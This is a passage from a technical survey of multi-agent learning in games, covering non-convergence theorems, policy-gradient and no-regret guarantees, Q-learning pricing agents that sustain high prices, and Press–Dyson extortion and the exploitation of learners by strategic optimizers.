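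One of their proofs uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from Player 2, Player 2 from Player 3, and Player 3 from Player 1. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. A slight change to Player 3's payoffs can move Player 1's equilibrium probability of choosing one action to, say, 0.51 and leave the other two players at 0.5. A rule that converges in the changed game must let Player 1 stay at 0.51 when the others are at 0.5. But Player 1 doesn't know Player 3's payoffs, so it must also stay at 0.51 in the original game, where its equilibrium probability is 0.5. Player 1 therefore has no tendency to return to 0.5 while the others are there, and the same argument applies to the other two players. This means the matrix that describes the rule near equilibrium has only zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues sum to zero, so they can't all have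 the negative real parts that convergence requires.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that use only current strategies. Under its definition, a rule converges only if the pull near the equilibrium is strong enough to show up in those eigenvalues. Rules can still succeed in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the other's. Randomness and memory also help. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that players who experiment at random and remember two rounds can almost surely reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, if the game has one. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) finds that an even simpler rule, in which players sometimes repeat their last action and otherwise switch to a best reply, succeeds in all but a vanishingly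 small fraction of the games that have such an equilibrium. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, let the players know everything about the game. They take a two-player game with three actions each, a relative of rock-paper-scissors, whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. They prove that no continuous, deterministic learning rule that depends only on current strategies has these equilibria as its only recurrent states. A state is recurrent if the players can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. The obstacle is topological. The loop has a hole in the middle and the space of all strategies does not, so a continuous flow can't gather the whole space onto the loop.

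Milionis and colleagues' theorem proves less than their summary of it, which says that some starting points never lead to a Nash equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that players who head for one chosen equilibrium do end up at an equilibrium, from every start and in every game. In the loop game, however, these players do not converge in a stricter, uniform sense, because small nudges can carry them along the loop, off it and back again. The loop depends on exact coincidences between payoffs that almost all games lack. But for approximate equilibria, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of up to about 0.09, Milionis and colleagues obtain an impossibility result that survives small changes to the payoffs.

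Players can follow a rule that heads straight for an equilibrium only if they know where it is. Biggar and colleagues prove that if players could compute each step of such a rule efficiently in all games, they could also find Nash equilibria efficiently, which most computer scientists think impossible. They conjecture that the same is true of every rule that always converges, but nobody has proved this. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) adds another topological limit, which holds even when players know the game completely. No continuous rule can keep players at rest at every first-order equilibrium and also draw them uniformly to the set of all such equilibria.

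Letcher studies parameters that can take any value, like the weights of a neural network. He calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only where all slopes are zero and almost never converges to a strict maximum, where every player could lower its loss by moving in any direction. He constructs a two-player game in which both losses grow without limit in every direction, but the only point where all slopes are zero is a strict maximum. In this game, a reasonable algorithm must either run off to infinite losses or keep moving forever. This can't happen with a single loss, because a loss that grows without limit in every direction always has a minimum.

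In a simpler game, Player 1's loss is xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4, and Player 2's is the negative of that. Each player would settle at 1 or −1 if the other's parameter stayed at 0, but the xy term shifts these points whenever the other player moves. Letcher proves that many learning methods, including LOLA, almost surely keep moving in this game when their steps are small. Adding a good rest point may not help, because the region from which learners reach it can be arbitrarily small. Letcher's paper leaves open whether such cycles are common in realistic multi-agent reinforcement learning.

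*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows that policy gradient can miss Nash equilibria in a standard control problem. Several players steer one linear system, and each tries to minimize a cost that is quadratic in the system's state and the player's own control. Every rest point of policy gradient in these games is a Nash equilibrium. But if H, the Jacobian of the players' combined gradients, has eigenvalues with both positive and negative real parts at an equilibrium, learners that start at random near it almost surely fail to converge to it, however small their steps. Mazumdar and colleagues sampled 1,000 two-player games for each of many settings, and between 0% and 25% of the games in a sample had such an equilibrium.

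In one of these games the eigenvalues were 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06, and the two negative ones allowed play to move away from the equilibrium. Players that started close to it ended up in a repeating cycle, and their average strategies over time did not match the equilibrium either. The researchers argue that estimating gradients from play would not have helped, because learners that do this follow the same underlying path. In zero-sum games of this type, equilibria can't have both positive and negative eigenvalues, and learners that start close enough to an equilibrium converge to it.

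### Where gradient learning does converge

Simultaneous gradient learning converges in Markov potential games. In these games, any change an agent makes to its policy changes its own expected reward by exactly as much as it changes a common function, the potential. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) shows that agents following their own gradients therefore increase the potential together, just as a single learner would. They reach a point where no agent could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy, in a number of steps that grows at most in proportion to 1/ε², or 1/ε⁶ if they estimate the gradients from play.

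The one-shot donation game has a potential, −c times the expected number of cooperators, and increasing it leads directly to mutual defection. The repeated game generally has no exact potential once policies respond to earlier moves. Leonardos and colleagues give other examples of games that have a potential in every state but not as a whole.

*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) examines which equilibria attract learners in any game. If the gradients at all nearby policies point at least partly towards an equilibrium, agents that start close enough converge to it with high probability. The result is strongest for strict equilibria, where each agent always takes the same action in a given state and would do worse by changing any of these choices. With a slightly modified update, agents reach these equilibria in a finite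 number of steps, even though the gradients are noisy.

Permanent defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is strict in this sense if play can start from any of the five situations, because cooperating with a permanent defector always lowers a player's payoff by 1. Mutual tit-for-tat isn't strict at a discount factor of 0.96, because each player would do better to forgive the other's slip than to punish it. The guarantee therefore covers permanent defection but not tit-for-tat, the best-known form of reciprocity.

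### Low regret and what it guarantees

Other guarantees concern averages over time. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight. If it plays aₜ in round t, the other players play bₜ, and u is its payoff, then after T rounds

regret = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ).

A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round falls to zero or below. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues recount a folk result that when every player in a game is a no-regret learner, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over joint actions under which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others follow the distribution. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, since regret per round is what a player would have gained per round from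 such a commitment.

The players' actions may never settle. Suppose two players of matching pennies cycle through heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads. After a full round, each has averaged 0 and would also have averaged 0 by always playing heads or always playing tails, so neither has any regret. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) stresses that only the time average converges, and Milionis and colleagues list cases in which such guarantees hold while the players' strategies diverge or move chaotically.

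In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against either move, so a player's regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. The share of rounds in which a no-regret learner cooperates must therefore approach zero. Two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate each have the largest possible regret, 1 per round. Regret is calculated with the other player's moves held fixed, so it leaves out the retaliation that defecting would have provoked.

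### When partners explore

Agents that estimate their gradients from play also face noise from their partners' exploration. Suppose an agent has n partners, each of which cooperates at random half the time, and the agent receives 2 from each one that cooperates. The agent's own choice changes its reward by 1, while its partners' choices add noise with a standard deviation of √n. The agent therefore needs about n times as many rounds as it would with one partner to detect the effect of its own choice equally reliably. Subtracting a baseline for the situation doesn't remove this noise, because the baseline can't account for what the partners did in that round.

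Rarely chosen actions make the estimates even noisier because the formula divides by the action's probability, so Leonardos and colleagues have their agents act at random a small fraction of the time. Their upper bound on the number of steps needed for ten times the accuracy grows 100-fold with exact gradients and a million-fold with estimated ones, though actual learning may be much faster.

Exploration can also mislead agents about which action is best, even when their interests coincide completely. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier illustrated this in 1998 with the climbing game, in which both players receive the same reward:

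| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Player 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both players to choose A. But when the partner chooses at random, Player 1 averages −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C, and Player 2 averages −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore learn to choose C, which gives a reward of 5. Player 1 can then raise the reward to 6 by switching to B, and Player 2 can raise it to 7 by also switching to B. They then stay with B, because a player who tries A gets −30.

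The players share one reward, so this is a potential game, and the outcome with a reward of 7 is a strict equilibrium. The convergence theorems hold, but the players still miss the outcome with a reward of 11. If the partner chooses only between A and B, A looks better than B only when the partner already chooses A at least 47% of the time.

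## Q-learners that come to cooperate or to keep prices high

Misleading estimates keep the players from the best outcome in the climbing game, but in a social dilemma they can keep agents cooperating. This can happen with Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for every action and updates only the one for the action just taken.

A Q-learner stores a table of values Q(s, a). Each is a running estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, s can be the pair of moves from the previous round. After taking action a, receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, the agent updates one entry:

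Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and with a small probability ε it explores.

Policy gradient changes an agent's behaviour gradually, but a Q-learner switches abruptly when one action's estimated value overtakes another's. Its estimate for an action it rarely takes may also reflect how its partner behaved long ago.

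### From permanent defection to Pavlov

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can move from permanent defection to Pavlov, their name for win-stay, lose-shift. Their experiments use payoffs of R = 3.6 for mutual cooperation, P = 2 for mutual defection, T = 3.8 for a lone defector and S = 1.8 for a lone cooperator. This is a donation game in which a cooperator gives up c = 0.2 to give the other player b = 1.8, so c/b is 1/9 instead of 1/2. The discount factor is 0.6.

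In the simplest version of the proof, the agents never explore, they start after a round of mutual defection, and defection has the higher estimate in every situation. Both players also use and update the same table. Since they start in the same situation, they always make the same move. Writing Q(CC, D) for the value of defecting after mutual cooperation, learning goes through three phases:

| Phase | Moves | Estimates that change | Values they approach | The phase ends when |
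|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | DD every round | Q(DD, D) | 5 | Q(DD, D) falls below Q(DD, C) |
| Lose-shift | CC and DD alternate | Q(DD, C) and Q(CC, D) | 7.5 and 6.5 | Q(CC, D) falls below Q(CC, C) |
| Pavlov | CC every round | Q(CC, C) | 9 | It does not end |

In the first phase, the update is

Q(DD, D) ← (1 − α) Q(DD, D) + α [P + γ Q(DD, D)],

which approaches P/(1 − γ) = 5. In the second phase, the agents cooperate after mutual defection and defect after mutual cooperation, so two entries take turns:

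Q(DD, C) ← (1 − α) Q(DD, C) + α [R + γ Q(CC, D)]

Q(CC, D) ← (1 − α) Q(CC, D) + α [P + γ Q(DD, C)].

In the third phase, Q(CC, C) approaches R/(1 − γ) = 9. Each phase takes a number of steps proportional to 1/α.

For the agents to get through all three phases, the initial values must satisfy

P/(1 − γ) < Q(DD, C) < R/(1 − γ) − (R − P)/(1 − γ²) < Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − γ).

With these payoffs, Q(DD, C) must start between 5 and 6.5, and Q(CC, C) between 6.5 and 9. Q(CC, C) must also start above Q(DD, D). The agents therefore need to start out optimistic about cooperation, but not too optimistic. If Q(DD, C) starts below 5, defecting never looks worse than cooperating, and the agents defect forever. If Q(CC, C) starts below 6.5, they can get stuck in the second phase, alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection for an average payoff of 2.8. If it starts above 9, it falls once they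 cooperate and can drop below Q(CC, D), and then they defect again. In the simulations, breaking any one of the three conditions kept the agents from reaching Pavlov.

The payoffs T and S do not appear in these equations because the two players always choose the same action, so neither learns what it would gain by defecting alone or lose by cooperating alone. The shared table removes the temptation that makes the game a dilemma. With separate tables and different starting values, the first agent to try cooperating would get 1.8 instead of 3.6. The proof also does not show agents learning to punish. Like Pavlov, these agents would defect after a round in which only one player cooperated, but only because they started out defecting in every situation and never updated those entries.

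When the agents explore, the other two payoffs can occur again. Pavlov then survives only if ε is small and the discount factor exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1/8 here. Bertrand and colleagues prove that agents that share a Q-table and explore a little still reach Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability if the learning rate is small enough. At ε = 0.2, none of their simulated agents learned to cooperate.

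They also trained a neural network in place of the table, first against a random player and then against itself, while reducing exploration from 1/2 to 0.01. It also went from permanent defection to Pavlov. In this case the agents did learn to punish, because they had started to cooperate after one-sided defections and went back to defecting after them only around iteration 6,000.

Q-learners are less certain to learn Pavlov when each keeps its own Q-table. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) simulated 1,000 pairs of independent Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma between sellers, where each could charge either a competitive or a monopoly price. Both agents ended up playing Pavlov in 41% of runs, grim trigger in 2.4% and permanent defection in 3.6%. In about 53%, their final strategies were not an equilibrium.

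Reaching Pavlov also took a long time. The agents started by choosing at random and gradually explored less. Pavlov became an equilibrium only after about 12,300 rounds, when the exploration rate ε had fallen to 0.29. Two agents that otherwise defect discover mutual cooperation only if both try cooperating in the same round. The probability of this was 2% by then and less than 0.01% by round 40,000. Reducing exploration ten times faster lowered the share of pairs that reached Pavlov or grim trigger from 46% to 16%.

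### High prices in a simulated market

Economists became interested in Q-learners because firms increasingly leave pricing to software. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms selling similar products at a unit cost of 1. The competitive price, the equilibrium of a single round, was about 1.47, and the price that maximized joint profit was about 1.92. In every period, each firm's Q-learner chose one of 15 prices, knowing both firms' prices from the period before. The agents explored less over time, and a session ended when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. This usually took between 400,000 and several million periods.

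The researchers measured profit on a scale from 0% for competition to 100% for monopoly. Across a wide range of learning and exploration settings, average profit was between 70% and 90%. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85%, and it fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't show that the agents have learned to collude, since they may have failed to discover that undercutting pays. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for a single period after training, then let both agents follow their learned strategies. If prices were high only because the agents hadn't learned that undercutting pays, the rival might not react and the cut would be profitable. If the rival had learned to punish price cuts, it would lower its own price and make the cut unprofitable.

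The rival lowered its price in response. When both firms had been charging 1.78, it went down to about 1.54 on average, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and cost the firm that made it 3–4% of its discounted profit. After a small cut, both firms reduced their prices further before raising them again. The researchers took this as a sign of punishment, because prices that were merely returning to their old level would not be expected to fall further first.

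Two controls supported this interpretation. Agents without memory, which can't punish, earned little more than competitive profits. Agents that discounted the future much more heavily, with a discount factor of 0.35, reached only 16%, and the coarse price grid could account for up to 12 of those percentage points.

### Cooperation without threats

Q-learners can also cooperate when punishment is impossible. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analyse agents whose only memory of earlier rounds is their estimates, and call the mechanism behind the cooperation spontaneous coupling.

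The process is easiest to follow in the standard game, with payoffs of −1, −2, −3 and 0, and agents that care only about the present round. While both cooperate, their estimates for cooperating stay near −1. Sooner or later one of them explores, earns 0 by defecting and begins to defect regularly. Its partner now gets −3 for cooperating and soon defects as well. Both then earn −2, and their estimates for defecting fall. But they now rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for cooperating still largely reflect the time when the other player cooperated. Eventually cooperating looks better again, and since both have been through the same bad rounds, they tend to return to it at about the same time.

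The result is a cycle in which the agents cooperate most of the time. Whether this cycle appears depends on the payoffs and the rate of exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if agents update the estimates for all actions at the same speed, the cycle disappears and they learn to defect. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes pricing simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which high prices likewise depended on updating only the estimate for the action taken. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute high prices to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategies.

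Coupling of this kind doesn't fully explain what Calvano and colleagues found. Their agents without memory priced almost competitively, so memory clearly mattered in their market. But this doesn't show that the agents used memory to deter each other. Den Boer and colleagues show that non-collusive strategies can produce the same fall and recovery in prices.

### What a forced deviation can establish

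In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the forced price cut with 1,024 newly trained pairs and added further tests. They switched off learning and exploration, so the results describe only the strategies the agents had already learned. Prices were by then 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

| Test | What deterrence would lead one to expect | Result |
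|---|---|---|
| Force one agent to cut its price for one period | The cut does not pay | It did not pay in 92% of pairs |
| Force one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level | Little reason to retaliate | The rival cut its price in 94% of pairs |
| Compute the best possible strategy against each agent's partner | No gain over the learned strategy | A gain of 17.5% on average |
| Pair the agent with a grim-trigger rival that starts at a cooperative price | The agent keeps its price up | 77% of agents undercut the rival within four periods |

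The second result, which Epivent and Lambin had found earlier, shows that a price war after a forced cut is not necessarily a response to being undercut. It does not rule out that the agents have reached an equilibrium, because an equilibrium can include a rule that punishes every departure from the usual prices, upwards or downwards.

The return to high prices is ambiguous for a similar reason. In 89% of pairs, all 225 combinations of past prices led back to the same price or cycle, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their sessions and concluded that the agents had learned to restart cooperation. Chance alone does not explain the recovery, because trained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 99% of trials, while randomly filled tables did so in only 70% and took almost three times as long. Training evidently makes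 the recovery faster and more reliable, but this can happen without either agent learning to deter the other.

The third test bears most directly on deterrence. A firm can deviate by cutting its price for one period and then returning to its old strategy, but it can usually do better by planning several prices ahead, taking the rival's reactions into account. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the best such plan for each agent and found that only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already doing as well as they could. The retaliation therefore deters simple undercutting but not the most profitable deviations, which the agents never discovered.

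Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions ended in an equilibrium, and that the average loss from not playing a best reply was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this calculation missed gains from longer plans because it considered only a single change of price followed by the agent's usual strategy. Insufficient training explains part of the gap. They trained only five pairs until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment, but the average gain from the best plan in those pairs was still 10.4%.

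Q-learning can produce effective punishment in other settings. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), it learned a rule that responds to a deviation with one period of competitive pricing, much as Pavlov does, and competitors did better by colluding with this rule than by undercutting it. However, *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning firms can become locked into high prices merely because they fail to find profitable undercutting. High prices could therefore reflect either punishment or a failure to learn, and forcing a price cut isn't enough to distinguish them. Searching for the best reply to each learned strategy is a stronger test.

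### New partners and different algorithms

Much of the cooperation disappears when Q-learners meet partners they did not train with. Calvano and colleagues paired agents from different sessions and let them continue learning without exploration. Profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way to the monopoly level, but the agents regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso turned learning off, and their agents' prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price.

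The result was just as low, at 14%, when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different sessions whose original pairs had settled on the same price. The low results were therefore not simply due to agents expecting different prices. Against nine fixed pricing rules, some of them cooperative, the average was 16%. These agents had learned how to coordinate with one particular partner, not a strategy of reciprocity they could use with others.

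Calvano and colleagues left open whether high prices would emerge between different learning algorithms. The tests with new partners don't settle this, because the agents had all learned by the same method. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that the simulated firms must all use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which would seem to require an agreement. It also reports that the first alternative pricing rule tested outperformed Q-learning, so a firm would have reason to abandon the algorithm on which the high prices depend. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence of widespread Q-learning in real pricing, and cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude.

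Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only where several competitors had adopted it. This is consistent with collusion between algorithms, but firms seldom disclose what software they use, so it is hard to know whether the algorithms were alike or had learned to punish price cuts.

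## How much a strategic player can extract from a learner

The simulated pricing agents learned together, and neither planned for the other's learning. A player that knows how its partner learns can choose its moves partly to influence what the partner learns, which can make the partner's readiness to adapt a weakness.

### Extortion

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player with a fixed memory-one policy can exploit a learner. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can impose a linear relation between the two average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They call policies that do this zero-determinant strategies, because a determinant equals zero in their proof. Their main example uses payoffs of 5 for a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a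 lone cooperator.

A simple accounting argument gives the same result. Over a long game between players X and Y, X's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so its changes from one round to the next must average zero. If X will cooperate in the next round with probability p, the change is p − 1 if X has just cooperated and p if X has just defected. X can choose its four probabilities, one for each outcome of the previous round, so that each change is proportional to some combination of the two players' payoffs in that round. Since the changes average zero, the same combination of the players' average payoffs must also be zero.

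Suppose X wants to gain three times as much as Y, counting gains from the mutual-defection payoff of 1. Press and Dyson call this an extortion factor of 3. X's gain minus three times Y's gain must then average zero, and X multiplies this difference by a constant to get the changes. The constant can be at most 1/13, because a larger one would require a negative probability. Press and Dyson choose half of that, 1/26.

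| Last round (X's move first) | X's gain | Y's gain | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain | Probability that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. X then averages 3.73 and Y 1.91, so X gains 2.73 and Y gains 0.91. X does better than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, and Y does worse.

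A learner that cares only about its own payoff still gives in. Any increase in Y's payoff raises X's by three times as much, and Y earns the most by always cooperating. Even if Y starts by always defecting, it gains by cooperating once after mutual defection. Y loses 1 in that round, but X then cooperates for an average of 7/13 of a round before both return to defection, which is worth 4 × 7/13, or about 2.15, to Y. Press and Dyson also simulated a gradient learner against an extortioner with a factor of 5. The learner ended up cooperating fully in every run, which gave X 3.94 and Y 1.59, but they did not prove that this always happens.

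In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, a player can extort a learner simply by reciprocating imperfectly. A reactive player that cooperates with probability 5/7 after cooperation and never after defection also has an extortion factor of 3. Its degree of reciprocity, 5/7, is above the threshold of 1/2, so a naive learner moves towards cooperation. Generous tit-for-tat has the same effect, but it always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. If the learner cooperates fully, the extortioner averages −0.71 and the learner −1.57, whereas mutual cooperation would give each −1.

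X can also fix Y's payoff at any level from 1 to 3 in Press and Dyson's game. If X cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 after CC, CD, DC and DD, Y's average payoff is 2 whatever Y does, so a gradient learner playing as Y has a gradient of zero. X can't fix its own payoff in this way.

Two extortioners gain nothing from each other. If each insists on three times the other's gain, both gains must be zero, and in practice the players get stuck in mutual defection because neither cooperates after it. Extortion therefore depends on one player adapting while the other does not. (Neural networks can discover extortion through training, and extortioners that keep learning can end up cooperating.)

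Press and Dyson point out that a partner who thinks the extortioner might change its policy can instead refuse to cooperate, in the hope of a better offer. Refusing lowers both players' payoffs, and if the extortioner never changes its policy, the partner gains nothing in return.

### How people respond to extortion

People often refuse to cooperate with an extortionate player. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them it was a program. The game used Press and Dyson's payoffs, with each point worth ten euro cents. Half the students faced an extortionate program and half a generous one. Against either program, students could expect to earn the most by always cooperating.

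The extortioners earned more than their human partners but less than the generous programs. The stronger extortioner, with a factor of 3, averaged 19.2 cents per round, about half of the 37.3 cents it would have earned under full cooperation. The two generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7 cents.

The students were reluctant to cooperate with extortioners from the start, although the paper's title could suggest that they first gave in and later rebelled. They cooperated in 30.3% of the first ten rounds and 39.7% of the last ten, an increase that was not statistically significant. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion refused to cooperate. With generous programs, cooperation rose from 53.0% to 76.0%.

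Refusing was a costly form of punishment. Students who cooperated 10% less with the stronger extortioner lost 1.1 cents per round and reduced the program's payoff by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues think that a wish for fairness explains the refusals better than slow learning, because the generous programs offered similar financial incentives to cooperate. But slow learning may explain part of the difference, because the extortioners opened with defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, so students had to cooperate at a loss before they could find out that cooperation paid.

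A later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. After learning, participants cooperated about as much with extortioners as with generous programs. This fits both explanations, since they had more time to learn and no human opponent to punish.

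Extortion between people seems to depend on their bargaining positions. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some participants had more power than their partners. In the treatment where partners could be replaced, powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1 cents, while powerful players who did not extort earned 22.1 cents.

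### The advantage of committing first

Extortion works on learners that discover how their own moves affect the other player's replies. Regret is calculated as if the other player's moves would have stayed the same, so in the prisoner's dilemma a strategic player cannot extort a no-regret learner or draw it into cooperation. In other games, a strategic player can still profit from the way such a learner adapts.

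The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, V. Suppose one player, the optimizer, publicly commits to a mix of actions, and the other, the learner, plays its best reply. V is the highest expected payoff the optimizer can get from such a commitment if the learner breaks ties in the optimizer's favour. It is at least as high as the optimizer's payoff in any Nash equilibrium of a single round.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compared this value with what an optimizer can earn per round in a long repeated game:

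| Learner | Game | Optimizer's long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Any no-regret learner | Any game in which the learner has no weakly dominated action | Can get arbitrarily close to V |
| Any no-regret learner | Payoffs sum to a constant, or the learner has only two actions | At most V |
| Low-swap-regret learner | Any | At most V |
| Mean-based learner | Some games in which the learner has three actions | Can exceed V |

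The optimizer can secure almost V by repeating the same mix in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is clearly the learner's best. Any other reply adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can give other replies in only a vanishing share of rounds.

A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. Many standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which makes an action exponentially more likely as its total payoff grows. Deng and colleagues use a game like the following to show how an optimizer can exploit such a learner. The optimizer's payoff is listed first.

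| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom against Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 against every reply. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

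Now let the optimizer play Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500. For simplicity, assume that the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. (A mean-based learner does nearly the same in a long game but switches more gradually.)

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end | Optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
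| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

The optimizer averages 0.9 per round, although it could get only 0 by committing. Mid has been the best reply since round 501, but the learner doesn't choose it because of its poor record in the first half. The learner earns a total of 0, the same as it would have earned by always playing Mid or Right. It therefore has no regret, even though the optimizer exploited its slow reaction.

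### Why low swap regret limits the gain

Swap regret exposes the learner's mistake. It measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each of its actions with another throughout the game, choosing a separate replacement for each action. If π(a) is the replacement for action a, then

swap regret = max over π of Σ [u(π(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

The learner in the example would have earned 450 more by playing Mid in every round where it played Right, so its swap regret is 450. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that a low-swap-regret learner in effect keeps a separate record for each action, covering the rounds in which it plays that action. After such a learner switched to Right, its record for Right would soon show that Mid was better. It would then move to Mid, and the optimizer would lose 2 per round instead of gaining 2.

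The same reasoning gives the general limit. Across the rounds in which the learner plays a certain action, the optimizer plays some mix of its own actions. If swap regret is low, the learner's action is close to a best reply to that mix. The optimizer could have obtained nearly the same result by committing to the mix, so it can't average much more than V in those rounds. This holds for each of the learner's actions, so it holds for the whole game. When the learner has only two actions, low ordinary regret implies low swap regret, which is why the example needs three.

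Low swap regret is also necessary for full protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without it, an optimizer can earn substantially more than V per round in some game. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to convert any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret, so this protection is fairly easy to get.

However, the protection can take a long time to become effective. Hartline gives a game with V = 0 in which the optimizer gains 1 each time the learner makes a mistake that lowers the learner's payoff by only ε. If ε is 0.01, a swap regret of 0.005 per round lets the optimizer gain 0.5 per round.

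### Whether learning is good for the learner

Low swap regret prevents this kind of manipulation, but it doesn't guarantee the learner a good payoff. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, asked when neither of two low-swap-regret learners would gain by switching algorithms. Against such a learner, a player does best in the long run by committing to its Stackelberg strategy. So unless learning already gives both players their Stackelberg values, at least one of them would gain by switching.

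This condition often fails. Brown and colleagues prove that in almost all games where every equilibrium requires randomizing, at least one player would earn substantially more by committing than by learning. Zero-sum games are an important exception. In some other games, a player facing a learner with low swap regret never does worse, and may do better, by using an algorithm that guarantees only low ordinary regret, a weaker property.

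The prisoner's dilemma meets the condition, but both players do poorly. Each player's Stackelberg value is −2, because the best reply to any fixed mix of actions is to defect. Two low-swap-regret learners earn this value by defecting, and neither can gain by committing to a fixed mix or to a policy that responds to earlier moves. The property that protects these learners from manipulation therefore also prevents a reciprocating partner from giving them a reason to cooperate.

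### Time, knowledge and computing power

Steering a learner takes time, and the optimizer needs to know how long the game will last. In the example, it earns nothing in the first half of the game and collects its whole gain at the end. If the optimizer kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, the learner would switch to Mid and the optimizer would lose 2 per round. To restart the scheme, it would have to play Top for another 4,500 rounds, losing 2 in each, before Left regained the lead. Guruganesh and colleagues found that in repeated contracts, too, uncertainty about the length of the interaction can reduce the advantage of steering.

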